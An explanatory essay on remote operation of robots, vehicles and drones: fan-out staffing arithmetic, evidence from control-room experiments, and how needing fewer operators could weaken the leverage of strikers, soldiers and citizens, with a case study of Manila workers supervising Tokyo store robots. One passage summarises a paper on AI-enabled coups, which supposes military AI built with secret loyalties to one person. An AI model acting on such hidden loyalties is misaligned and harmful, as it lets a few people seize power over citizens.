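# Remote operation of robots, vehicles and drones, and what it does to the leverage of workers and citizens

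## How remote operation works and how many people it takes

Remote operation means controlling a machine from somewhere else, whether the next room or another continent. In 2001 surgeons in New York operated on a patient in Strasbourg through a robot, and in 2019 Paris firefighters sent a remote-controlled machine into the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame. Military crews fly drones on the far side of the world. Driverless taxis also depend on remote operation, though less visibly. Their software cannot yet handle everything a human driver can, so people in control centres help when a car gets stuck. Some of them are offshore operators, who work in a different country from the machine.

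The number of remote operators matters for politics as well as business. Workers who can strike and soldiers who can refuse an order have some power over employers and governments, partly because there are so many of them. If a few thousand operators came to do what hundreds of thousands of workers or soldiers once did, that power might shrink well before any machine was fully autonomous. Operator leverage is what the operators can win or prevent by stopping work or refusing an order. Citizen leverage is what the population at large can win or prevent because rulers and owners need its labour or obedience. The two can move in opposite directions, but both depend on how many machines one person can run.

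### From camera to command

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes how remote operation works for a road vehicle. Cameras and other sensors record the surroundings. The raw data are too bulky for a wireless network, so software on the vehicle compresses them, and software at the control centre unpacks them and shows them on monitors. The operator decides what to do and enters the decision with a mouse, buttons or a steering wheel. The workstation may process that input, for instance by joining a few clicked points into a path, before sending it to the vehicle. A controller on the vehicle can block a steering command that would cause a collision, and the vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop if the connection fails.

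*Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) explains that a keyboard or joystick is often too crude for controlling a humanoid robot, so engineers measure the operator's movements with sensor suits, cameras or a wearable frame. Software then adapts those movements to the robot's different proportions, and a control loop on the robot calculates the command for each joint. Some systems also send forces back so that the operator feels what the robot touches.

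Every step between the machine and the operator adds latency, the delay between what happens at the machine and what the operator sees or commands. Long distances and poor networks increase it, and poor networks may also lose some of the data.

### Three modes of control

Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a movement and acts on the plan through the steering, throttle and brakes. Shi and colleagues classify remote operation by where the human's input enters this sequence. A human whose input goes straight to the "act" stage is driving, while one whose input enters only at the "sense" or "plan" stage is assisting a vehicle that still drives itself. The operator's equipment doesn't determine the category, because a company could give its assistants a steering wheel and use their movements only as a hint about whether to avoid an object ahead.

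Teleoperation is direct control of a machine's movements by a person at a distance. (Some engineers use the word for every kind of remote operation, but the narrower sense is the useful one for counting people.) For example, *I am both here and there* (Barbareschi, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a café in Tokyo that employs 65 disabled people, who live in different parts of Japan and serve customers through robots. They explain the menu and take orders through small robots on the tables, and move about the floor with larger ones on wheels. Up to seven remote workers are on shift at a time, normally with one robot each. Even this work is slightly automated, since the small robots' arms move only in preset gestures such as a wave.

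In remote assistance, a person advises a machine or approves its actions from a distance, but the machine keeps control of its own movements. For example, a driverless car might stop because its software has mistaken a shadow on the road for an obstacle. A person looks at the camera image and confirms that the car can drive over the shadow, and the car then continues by itself.

In supervisory control, one person watches several largely self-running machines and steps in when needed. An attendant looking after a row of self-checkout tills does this job at close range. The term describes how a person's attention is divided, so it overlaps with the other two, because a supervisor may either give advice or take control. In a vehicle control centre proposed by the researchers Schrank and Kettwich, some people manage the fleet, others drive single vehicles, and a coordinator keeps track of every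 incident.

Latency does the most harm in teleoperation, because every correction arrives late. A car at 120 kilometres an hour travels 33 metres during a one-second delay, plus whatever distance it covers while the operator reacts. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studied drone control rooms before self-driving cars, has argued with co-authors that it would be unsafe to make a remote operator take over a fast vehicle within seconds. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) reports that they consider remote takeover suitable only for vehicles that are moving at less than 10 miles an hour or have already pulled over.

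Slow work tolerates more delay. In *From Canada to Japan* (Capy, Kwok and colleagues, 2025), 24 people in Canada used a robot arm to move a bottle 40 centimetres, once with an arm in the same room and once with one in Japan, watching by video both times. The delay to Japan averaged about a second and sometimes grew. Three-quarters of the participants finished the task with the arm in Japan, against 96% with the local arm. The robot, bottle and grip also differed between the two setups, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the delay. But most of these untrained participants managed a simple task across 10,000 kilometres over an ordinary video call, which makes offshore work with slow machines plausible.

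In remote assistance, a late answer usually delays the car without causing a loss of control, because the car does its own braking and steering. But when an assistant tells a car to ignore something it has detected, or sends it into an area its software would have avoided, the car may no longer be able to prevent a collision by itself. Shi and colleagues say that the assistant must then watch continuously, so delay matters again.

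For supervisors the network is often the smaller part of the delay. A person with several machines to watch may simply not notice that one is in trouble, and according to Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, that lapse can last from seconds to minutes. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.)

### Moving work and concentrating it

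Remote operation affects staffing in three different ways, one of which saves no labour.

If one person steers each machine remotely, the work moves elsewhere but still takes as many people. The move can change who does the work and which country's laws apply. The employer may save money by hiring where wages are low. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes this as the only cost advantage of having a remote driver for every vehicle, and suggests that developers may never staff their fleets that way.

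Sharing operators among machines that are often idle somewhat reduces the number of people needed. A shop assistant has to stay in the shop when there are no customers, but a remote operator can switch to another shop. The Tokyo café tried a version of this with a new system that let one worker control several robots, greeting guests through the robot at the entrance and then looking after them through others as they sat down and ordered. The designers wanted to give disabled workers more control over their work, not to cut staff, but a company could cut staff the same way, because a robot at the door needs an operator only when somebody walks in. The saving depends on quiet periods falling at different times, since shops that all fill up at noon need nearly as many operators then as they have robots.

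Supervision saves the most labor because, when machines do most of the work unaided, one person can look after many of them working at the same time.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of machines that one person on duty can serve "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, express it with a short formula:

machines per operator = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

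Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again, including time spent thinking as well as using the controls. In pure teleoperation, neglect time is close to zero, so each operator can handle only one machine.

Suppose a hypothetical machine runs for 57 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help. The formula divides the full 60-minute cycle by the 3 minutes of help, so one operator can serve at most 20 such machines.

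Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 4.2 employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works 40. Ten thousand manual posts therefore need about 42,000 workers. If each operator handles 20 machines, ten thousand machines need 500 operators on duty at any moment, or about 2,100 employees. The table compares these figures with a case in which machines share operators because each machine needs one for only a third of the day, at evenly spread times.

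| Arrangement for 10,000 machines | Machines per operator | Operators on duty | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One remote operator for each machine | 1 | 10,000 | 42,000 |
| Operators shared across idle machines | 3 | 3,333 | 14,000 |
| One person supervising many machines | 20 | 500 | 2,100 |

The ratio depends partly on what performance the owner will accept. An owner who tolerates slower or worse service gets a longer neglect time and can employ fewer operators without improving the software. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Better software does not always help, because the gain may disappear if a cleverer robot takes much longer to instruct.

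### Why real ratios are lower

One operator could serve at most 20 of the invented machines, and doing so would keep the operator busy every minute of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit lowers the figure to 14 machines per operator and raises the payroll from 2,100 to 3,000 people.

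An operator can solve only one difficult problem at a time, so a machine may have to wait while the operator helps another. It also waits when the operator has not noticed its problem. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the formula, so the ceiling becomes one plus neglect time divided by the sum of interaction time and waiting time. If each machine in the invented example waits an average of 3 minutes before its 3 minutes of help begin, the ceiling falls from 20 machines per operator to 10.5, and 10,000 machines need 4,000 employees.

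More machines also make each intervention slower. Olsen and Goodrich break an intervention into four steps: choosing which robot to help, grasping its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as a command. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows. They suspect that the effort of grasping a new situation is the main limit on how many robots one person can control, however capable the robots become.

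A large control centre can reduce the queueing problem because chance variations in demand tend to even out across many machines. If the 20 hypothetical machines got into trouble at random, two or more would need help at once about a quarter of the time, and a lone operator would keep falling behind. With 10,000 machines, about 500 would need help at any moment, and rarely more than 565, so a shared pool of operators would need only a modest reserve. However, each operator would keep having to help unfamiliar machines in unfamiliar places.

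But pooling fails when a single cause stops many machines at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* considers an emergency that affects automated vehicles over a wide area, and compares 147,000 simultaneous requests for help with 19,072 remote drivers in the United States, or nearly eight vehicles for each driver. A company gets the large savings from pooling only if it staffs for ordinary days, which leaves it with too few drivers for such an emergency.

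### What the experiments found

The formula has held up fairly well in the laboratory, at modest numbers. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested it in 2004 on simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Eight people competed for cash prizes, because earlier paid volunteers had not tried very hard. Each had 18 robots available, far more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were making progress on average. The average was 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 for robots that could plan a short way ahead. For the planning robots, it rose to 9.1 in a less cluttered maze, and it fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when people had to scroll on a smaller screen.

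The software, the surroundings and the display all changed the ratio, and nobody came close to keeping all 18 robots busy. The conditions were also favorable, since the simulated robots never crashed or broke down.

In a simulated air attack studied by Cummings and Mitchell, one person supervised four drones that flew planned routes to their targets. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened and gave the commands to arm and fire. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of drones one person could handle by up to 67%. Most of that waiting occurred because operators had lost track of what was going on. In a highly automated version, where the operator intervened only in exceptional cases, the prediction still fell by 36%. Automation removed much of the queueing, but operators still had to notice when a drone needed them. Cummings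 and Mitchell warn that people miss things when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded, which is a problem for plans to give one supervisor many machines that rarely need help.

For cars, the best evidence on simultaneous requests comes from Colley and colleagues. They asked 23 people with no experience of remote control to guide between one and four automated cars through road works, with 120 seconds to deal with all of them. The cars handled their own speed and collision avoidance. Participants picked one of several paths suggested by the software, clicked a series of points or drew the path by hand. As cars were added, people missed more requests and left cars waiting longer, and their workload rating rose from 5.5 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale. Averaged along the route, the cars strayed 17 to 34% further from the middle of the lane with two to four cars than with one. The method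 of control affected workload about as much as the number of cars did, with a rating of 6.1 for picking a suggested path and 9.7 for drawing by hand.

All the requests in the experiment arrived together, which reproduced a bad moment rather than an average one, so the result doesn't mean that an operator can oversee only four cars. With the invented machines above, a fleet would have to include 80 for an average of four to need help at once. On the other hand, the simulation had no latency, and no trial lasted more than two minutes.

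Much larger numbers come from military research. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies field exercises that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held at US Army urban training sites, where a single commander directed a mixed swarm of robots. The exercises grew until the last one had more than 100 vehicles. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the commanders selected a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments to it instead of steering the vehicles. Every ten minutes they reported their workload, stress and fatigue. Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, though only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commanders completed their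 missions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on work in the same programme, describes an exercise meant to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

These results are consistent with the smaller ones, because the fan-out formula assumes independent machines, each with its own problem. A swarm has one task, so a single command can move dozens of vehicles. A hundred taxis on different streets are in separate situations, which no single command can cover. One person may therefore come to direct many machines sooner where the machines act together, as in an attack or a search, than where each serves a different customer.

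### Drones and self-driving cars

Cummings served in US Navy flight operations in the early 1990s. Later, as a doctoral student, she sat beside drone crews in their trailers and looked for ways to improve remote supervision. She is now a professor of robotics at George Mason University. She writes in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that robotaxi companies are repeating many of the mistakes the military made in the early days of drones. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises her article and lists five military problems from it, starting with communication delay.

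Her earlier research suggests why the warning deserves attention. Drone designers also hoped that automation would let one person handle many aircraft, but the simulation with four drones showed how much of the expected gain disappears when a supervisor loses track. Cars are in some ways harder to supervise, because a drone can often circle while it waits for instructions, whereas a car that stops for them stands in traffic. In the road-works simulation, a neglected car soon caused a jam behind it. However, a car can be safe when stationary, while an aircraft has to keep flying. The comparison gives good reason to distrust high ratios of vehicles to supervisors announced in advance, but it does not show that they are impossible.

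*Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes how military drones originally had several operators each, and how the armed forces were trying to invert that ratio so that one person could control several aircraft.

### The support crew

The fan-out formula counts only the people who steer, advise or watch, and leaves out those who maintain, load, fuel, repair and recover the machines. A machine that runs for 57 minutes without an operator still needs somebody to charge it, clean it and fetch it when it breaks down, and most of that work has to happen where the machine is. PBS's *How Dumb Are Drones?* notes that a military drone needs considerable support in both equipment and people. The experiments also relied on support staff. A researcher stood beside the robot arm in Japan with a hand near the emergency button, and a team from a US Navy research centre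 ran the exercises in which one commander directed a swarm. The 2,100 employees in the example are therefore only the operators. Better driving software does little to reduce the number of mechanics, loaders and recovery drivers, who can also stop work.

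## Why large numbers of workers and soldiers gave citizens leverage

A mechanic who refuses to repair a fleet of machines has power only if the owner needs the machines and cannot quickly find another mechanic. The same is true of miners, dockers and soldiers. For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, employers and rulers needed enormous numbers of workers and soldiers, and many historians and social scientists believe this need helped ordinary people win better wages, the vote and the welfare state. Their arguments concern both strikes and armies.

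### Power from position

*Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) distinguishes two sources of workers' power. Associational power comes from organising in unions, parties or works councils. Structural power comes simply from workers' place in the economy, so even workers without a union may have some.

*Forces of Labor* (Silver 2003), a history of labour unrest since 1870, divides structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when employers struggle to replace them because their skills are scarce or unemployment is low. They have workplace bargaining power when a stoppage in one place halts work elsewhere. A few people on an assembly line can idle a whole plant by stopping work, and a strike at a plant that makes a key part can halt every factory that uses it.

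Workers can have power in the workplace without large numbers or great skill. John Dunlop, an American economist who had dealt with wildcat strikes as a wartime labour administrator, wrote in 1949 that successful unions depended on workers in a "strategic" position. New Politics' *Labor Power and Strategy* recounts that he added that strategic did not mean skilled. Silver describes poor countries where relatively small groups of workers in a big export industry, or on the docks and railways that served it, could disrupt the entire economy.

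On this view, a few thousand remote operators might be as powerful as the hundreds of thousands of workers they replaced, but their position may not be enough. The historian John Womack emphasises position so heavily that he treats associational power as usually marginal. The labour scholar Katy Fox-Hodess objects that popular, moral or political support can be crucial to a union's campaign (reported in LAWCHA 2025). A workforce of hundreds of thousands already has much of that support through its members' families, neighbours and votes, while a few thousand operators would have to win it from strangers.

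Wright also argues that workers and employers can both gain. Once unions are strong enough, he says, they can raise profits by organising training and making workers readier to accept new technology. Owners may therefore have made some concessions willingly, in return for workers' cooperation. They need less of that cooperation when machines do most of the work.

### Coal and oil

The best-known historical argument about workers' numbers and position, in Mitchell's *Carbon democracy* (2009), compares coal with oil. Late nineteenth-century industry ran on coal, which travelled from a few mining districts through a small number of railways, canals and ports. Mitchell argues that this gave the many workers at the main junctions a new kind of political power, because they could cut off a country's energy. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as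 the average for major industries. Coal strikes in 1889 shocked the German Kaiser into dropping Bismarck's hard line and supporting labour reforms. The following year, about 260,000 people stopped work in the coalfields of England and Wales. Strikes often spread from the mines to the railways and docks. In Mitchell's account, the danger to energy supplies helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept universal suffrage and welfare programmes.

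Oil needed fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy, since underground pressure drives it to the surface. Its workers stayed above ground, where managers could watch them, while coal miners had worked in small chambers and made many of their own decisions. Pipelines replaced railways. Tankers didn't need crews to shovel coal, and their owners could escape labour laws by registering the ships abroad. If a strike closed one oilfield, a company could send its tankers to another. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree with a single trunk and the oil network to an electrical grid, where the flow can switch paths. After the Second World War, American planners helped move Europe from coal to oil, partly to weaken the miners.

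Oil workers could still find places to block, but even an excellent position gave them no defence against armed force. In 1948 Iraqi strikers shut a pumping station called K3, which also supplied fuel to other stations on the pipeline, and held it for two weeks. The company surrounded them with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. They set out to march on Baghdad, 250 kilometres away, but walked into a police trap at Fallujah, and their leaders went to prison. Strikers could also lose because their opponents could replace them. In 1936 the British defeated a strike in Haifa by putting naval engineers in charge of the trains and bringing in Jewish workers to keep the port and refinery open.

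Both defeats took place under governments that did not depend on the strikers' votes. This complicates the comparison with British or German miners, whose countries differed politically from Iraq or Palestine, because the different outcomes may not be due only to the technological differences between coal and oil. Mitchell traces a historical pattern without testing it statistically, and he acknowledges that many of the coal strikes failed. His evidence is good support for the claim that numbers and position strengthened workers, but it does not show how much they contributed to democracy.

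Remote operation resembles the oil industry in several ways. It needs few workers for what it produces, the employer can record every command, and a company with two control centres can move work from one to the other.

Silver's history gives some reason for caution about such parallels. The assembly line strengthened labour movements, although early observers expected it to end them because it made craft skills obsolete and filled factories with unorganised newcomers. When manufacturers later moved production to cheaper countries such as Brazil, South Africa and South Korea, workers there built powerful new movements that also helped bring democracy. Offshore operators might do the same, but those movements grew in mass-production industries with large workforces, and their political gains went to the countries where the factories were. If operators in one country run machines in another,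 citizens of the second country gain nothing from a labour movement in the first.

### Mass armies and political concessions

The idea that military technology affects who governs is at least as old as Aristotle. He observed that when cities grew and heavily armed foot soldiers became more important than cavalry, more people gained a share in government.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski turned the idea into a general theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). In his view, economic power ultimately comes from the ability to compel people by violence. HNN's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) quotes his conclusion that those who wield military power almost always form the top layer of society. His military participation ratio is the share of a population that takes part in fighting. He expected less inequality where the ratio is high, because rulers need the goodwill of many people, and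 more where it is low, because a small warrior class can keep the rest down. *The Economics of Social Stratification in Premodern Societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2014) models this mathematically for farming societies. When warriors become more expensive to raise relative to peasants in the model, they become a smaller share of the population and inequality grows in their favour.

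*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) has the best data on when rulers needed large armies, covering army sizes for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army mostly had to feed itself from the land it crossed, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Armies grew sharply after 1859, the year France first made major use of railways in a war, and states could now put as much as a tenth of their population in uniform. Armies shrank again after about 1970, as missiles and guidance systems let states deliver explosives accurately from a distance. The French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army, made no statistically significant difference to army size across the 13 countries.

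The evidence that railways affected army size is stronger than the evidence that cruise missiles did. Governments expecting a war generally took control of existing railways instead of laying more track, which makes it less likely that railways grew because governments wanted bigger armies. Onorato and colleagues have no similar evidence for cruise missiles.

Mass armies may also have won concessions for the people who served in them. Earlier research cited by Onorato and colleagues links the mass wars of the twentieth century to a steep fall in the income share of the rich and a shift towards progressive taxes, and many scholars credit those wars with helping to create the welfare state. Silver's explanation is that governments needed workers both at the front and in the factories, so they expanded workers' rights to keep them loyal.

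These are mostly associations, and the world wars changed so much else that the effect of army size is hard to isolate. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union are obvious counterexamples, since both put millions of people into uniform without allowing them free elections. It is also unclear whether broad service gives citizens a say over war itself. Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, calls the evidence "at best inconclusive" for the common belief that conscription restrains leaders by spreading the burden of war across the population.

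### When soldiers refuse

Soldiers have more direct leverage when a ruler orders them to attack their fellow citizens, because they can refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, much of the garrison joined the crowds it was supposed to disperse, and the tsar abdicated within days. A large army is vulnerable to this because it has to recruit widely, so some of its soldiers will have friends or relatives among the protesters.

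Statistical evidence on disloyal soldiers comes from conventional wars. In *Divided Armies*, the political scientist Jason Lyall argues that people whom a state has mistreated are more likely to desert, defect or even fight their comrades. According to ISSF, which publishes scholarly reviews on international security, commanders who doubt their soldiers' loyalty also split up units and choose inferior tactics to prevent mutiny. Soldiers facing a demonstration have different choices from those facing an enemy army, so these findings apply only loosely to the repression of protests. They do suggest that a ruler weakens his army when he mistreats people he needs to fight in it.

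In other cases, large numbers gave civilians little protection. Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men. Before its first massacre of Jewish civilians in occupied Poland, in 1942, its commander offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to the task, and only about a dozen stepped forward. A large army has more people who might refuse an order, but also more who can replace them. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government had many other generals and brought in units from several military regions.

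### The end of "people power"

In March 2014 the economics writer Noah Smith argued that drones could end the military importance of ordinary people. He made the case in a blog post, *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, and in an essay for the news site Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*.

Smith argues that guns forced rulers to motivate large groups of people. Warrior-noblemen who had trained all their lives dominated medieval battles until a farmer with a gun and two weeks of practice could shoot one off his horse. After that, even tyrants such as Stalin and Mao had to win some popular support to stay in power. Smith expects this to change once robot armies become cheaper than infantry, because their owners, whom he calls "Robot Lords", will no longer need that support. He is most worried about what happens if robots also take over most jobs. The usual remedy is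 to tax the rich and pay everyone else, but owners who neither need the public's work nor fear its anger could refuse. Smith compares such a society with oil states, whose governments get their income from natural resources instead of their people's labour.

The dates fit the theory badly. Guns were in wide use for centuries before most people could vote, and armies of millions came only with the railway. The economist Brad DeLong, who thinks Smith is broadly right about drones, dates the decline of massed infantry to as early as 1810. DeLong writes in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* (2026) that success in attack then came to depend on very expensive forces such as battleships, bombers and armoured divisions. Voting rights therefore spread while expensive machines were already taking over the battlefield. But it still took millions of people to build, supply and accompany those machines.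 If military power did help ordinary people, it was probably because rulers needed so many of them, and the low price of guns mattered less than Smith supposed.

In Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* (November 2025), Smith wrote that the war in Ukraine had vindicated his military prediction. He also noted that humans still pilot today's drones. An enemy can jam the link between pilot and drone, the pilots have to stay fairly close to the front, and the supply of skilled operators limits how many drones can fly at once. He expects AI to remove these limits soon. In his 2014 essay, he had also noted that existing drones were remote-controlled, and he feared only autonomous ones. Neither essay considers at any length what happens to people power until then, while an army still depends on human operators but needs far fewer of them than it once needed soldiers.

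*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to coups. It observes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. AI systems that could do all this work and were loyal to one person would end that reliance. Strikes and civil disobedience after a coup might then fail, because AI could take over the strikers' jobs. The paper also warns that developers could build secret loyalties into military systems, or that a few people could monopolise the most powerful AI.

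Forethought's scenarios involve AI that surpasses top human experts and military robots that need no human operators. While people still steer the machines, anyone plotting a coup has to persuade them. Forethought notes that the human operators of today's military AI systems are responsible for keeping their use within the law. But it also observes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening, which applies to remote operation too. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so the size of an army has never been complete protection against a determined minority within it. Remote operation could increase the danger by giving a minority of that size control over far more force.

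### Two illustrative models

Two simple models help to show what changes when fewer people are needed. All the numbers in them are invented.

In the recruitment model, a ruler can get his orders obeyed if there are at least as many people willing to do the jobs as there are jobs to fill. Suppose that a country has 30 million adults and that 0.5% of them, or 150,000, would agree to suppress their fellow citizens. A ruler who needs 300,000 enforcers has to offer something to reluctant people, or conscript them and risk a mutiny. Now suppose that each operator can run 20 machines and each machine does the work of one enforcer. The ruler then needs only 15,000 operators, a tenth of the number who are willing. The share of adults who must be willing has fallen from one in 100 to one in 2,000.

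With ten candidates for every job, the ruler can also pick the most loyal tenth, who are less likely than conscripts to refuse an order later. Recruiting abroad would enlarge the pool. But if only one in 20 of the willing could learn to operate the machines, the ruler would have 7,500 candidates for 15,000 jobs. The model also treats willingness as fixed, when it depends on pay, propaganda and what the ruler orders people to do.

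The stoppage model concerns strikes:

leverage ≈ loss per day × replacement time

The earlier staffing example compared 42,000 workers on site with 2,100 remote operators who each supervise 20 machines. Assume that a strike by either group stops the whole business and costs the owner $2 million a day, and that the owner needs 60 days to replace the large workforce but only 10 to replace the small one.

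| | Workers on site | Remote operators |
|---|---|---|
| People on strike | 42,000 | 2,100 |
| Loss per day | $2 million | $2 million |
| Replacement time | 60 days | 10 days |
| Total loss | $120 million | $20 million |
| Loss per striker | about $2,900 | about $9,500 |

A strike by the operators does only a sixth as much damage as a strike by the old workers, even though each operator accounts for more than three times as much damage as each old worker. The total is lower entirely because operators can be replaced faster. If they also took 60 days to replace, the 2,100 operators could do as much damage as the 42,000 workers. If they needed a licence that took a year to earn, they could do six times as much.

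The formula overstates leverage when strikers run out of money before the owner finds substitutes, or when the machines can keep running for a while without help. It understates leverage when customers leave for good.

### Reasons to doubt the worry

Small groups are easier to organise than large ones. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A successful strike benefits even the workers who did not join it, so each worker is tempted to let the others take the risk. One person's absence makes no visible difference in a group of hundreds of thousands, but in a small group each member's contribution matters and the others notice who is missing. Two thousand operators could therefore be more united, and more willing to strike, than the workforce they replaced.

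Small numbers also help the employer, who can watch 2,000 people closely, offer them all a rise or find out who the organisers are. Olson thought that small groups often pursued their own interests at the expense of larger ones. Well-organised operators may win excellent pay without doing anything for the public.

A more practical objection is that a robot army would still need a large support crew. Even a weapon that can choose its own target needs people to position, fuel and arm it. The US Air Force has estimated that it takes about 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. A tyrant might threaten to turn the machines on mechanics who refuse to work, but carrying out the threat would require willing mechanics at another base and would start a civil war inside the armed forces.

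In the recruitment model, if each of the 15,000 operators needs nine support workers, the force employs 150,000 people, which is everyone willing to join. If each operator needs ten, the ruler can't recruit enough people.

That calculation assumes that a mechanic has to be as willing to take part as the person who fires. Many people who would refuse to shoot at a crowd might repair an engine, particularly if they do not know where the machine is going next. A would-be tyrant also does not have to recruit the crew for a tyrannical purpose, because a legitimate government can build the force for national defence, with the public's approval, and a later leader can inherit it and its staff. The number of helpers per machine is also a poor guide to the labour saved, because a drone that flies for a whole day may do the work of several aircraft with shorter flights. The need for support crews does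 constrain small, secret forces, but it constrains an established government much less.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that rights depend more on institutions than on the need for labour. There is some evidence for this in the United States, where employers still need workers, yet strikes have virtually disappeared. Rhomberg, in *The Return of Judicial Repression*, blames laws and court rulings that undermined the right to strike. Rosenfeld (2005), in *Desperate Measures*, examined nearly every authorised stoppage between 1984 and 2002 and found that striking was no longer associated with higher wages.

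Rights can also survive where a government has little need of its people's labour. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one after the oil money came in. Similarly, Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Institutions therefore make a sudden collapse of rights less likely when labour loses its importance. They offer less protection over several decades, because many of the unions and parties that defended these rights drew their strength from workers whom employers could not do without. The American case also shows that governments and courts can take legal protections away. An army protects democracy only as long as its members share the public's commitment to it, and a ruler with ten applicants for every post can choose recruits who do not.

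### Operator leverage and citizen leverage

Several of these objections are about the power of operators, but the worry is about the power of citizens. Suppose 2,100 operators strike and win a large pay rise. Their operator leverage is high, but citizen leverage has still fallen, because the 39,900 people whose jobs have gone can no longer stop anything by staying at home.

Armed force works in much the same way. Drone operators may save demonstrators' lives by refusing to fire on them, but the demonstrators then depend on the consciences of a few thousand people whom the government chose. With a mass army, the government would have needed the obedience of many of the demonstrators or their relatives.

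The two kinds of leverage rise and fall together only when the operators come from the general public and share its interests. An offshore operator may be able to stop a foreign company's operations but have no vote and no relatives in the country where the company's machines work.

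## Store robots in Tokyo operated from Manila

About 60 people in Manila look after robots that restock drinks in convenience stores in Tokyo. They work for Astro Robotics, a Philippine company, and Telexistence, a Tokyo startup founded in 2017, supplies the robots. The journalist Michael Beltran described their work in October 2025 for the news site Rest of World. This is one of the few cases in which offshore operators already do physical work in another country every day.

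### A dropped can

Japanese convenience stores sell cold drinks from a refrigerated cabinet that customers open at the front and staff fill from behind. The staff work in the cold and lift heavy stock. Telexistence's earlier robot, the TX SCARA, has an arm and a camera and moves along a rail between the stock shelves and the back of the cabinet. Its software scans the customers' shelves to identify what needs restocking, and it can move up to 1,000 containers a day, according to *One Cool Robot*. A shop worker still has to put the drinks on the stock shelves first.

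The robot normally works alone. When it drops a can, an operator in Manila is alerted. The operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to help recover the can, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, which quotes Beltran's report. The robot then resumes work by itself. Astro's staff therefore spend most of a shift in supervisory control and switch to teleoperation when a robot needs help. A connection delay does little harm because the can stays where it fell and the robot can wait.

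Operators in Manila can't fix every fault remotely. *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026) includes an online comment from somebody who had worked beside one of the robots. They complained that it often went wrong, that each fault meant using an iPad or calling someone, and that people could trip over its rails. The comment is anonymous, so it is weak evidence of how often the robots fail. But a broken motor needs a person in the shop, and Telexistence (2026) is recruiting mechanics in Japan to install and maintain the machines.

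### Fifty robots or twenty-one

Beltran reported that the robots were in more than 300 stores and that Astro's staff monitored them day and night. The robots needed help about 4% of the time, and the operators earned between $250 and $315 a month, according to Slashdot's summary of the report, *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* repeats Beltran's figure that one operator could supervise up to 50 robots at once.

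Fifty robots is probably the most that one operator can watch, and the average is much lower. Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 employees, so a staff of 60 puts about 14 people on duty at a time. If each of the 300 stores has one robot, that makes roughly 21 robots per operator. If everyone on duty watched 50, six people would be enough, and Astro would need only about 25 employees.

Part of the difference may arise because some of the 60 are managers, trainees or cover for holidays and sickness, or because Astro hired ahead of new orders. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) said training would be a focus of the company's work.

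The 4% is harder to interpret. If it is a share of the robots' working time, the fan-out formula gives a ceiling of 25 robots per operator. An operator with 50 would have an average of two robots needing help at any moment and could never catch up. Even 21 robots would keep an operator busy for 84% of the shift, above the 70% at which people's performance tends to suffer.

The 4% could instead be the share of drinks that go wrong. A robot moving its maximum of 1,000 drinks a day would then need 40 rescues, and an operator with 50 robots working at that rate would get a call every 43 seconds, which sounds unmanageable. If a typical store needed only 300 drinks a day, the calls would come about every two and a half minutes. One person might then cope with 50 robots as long as most rescues were quick, so both figures could be right.

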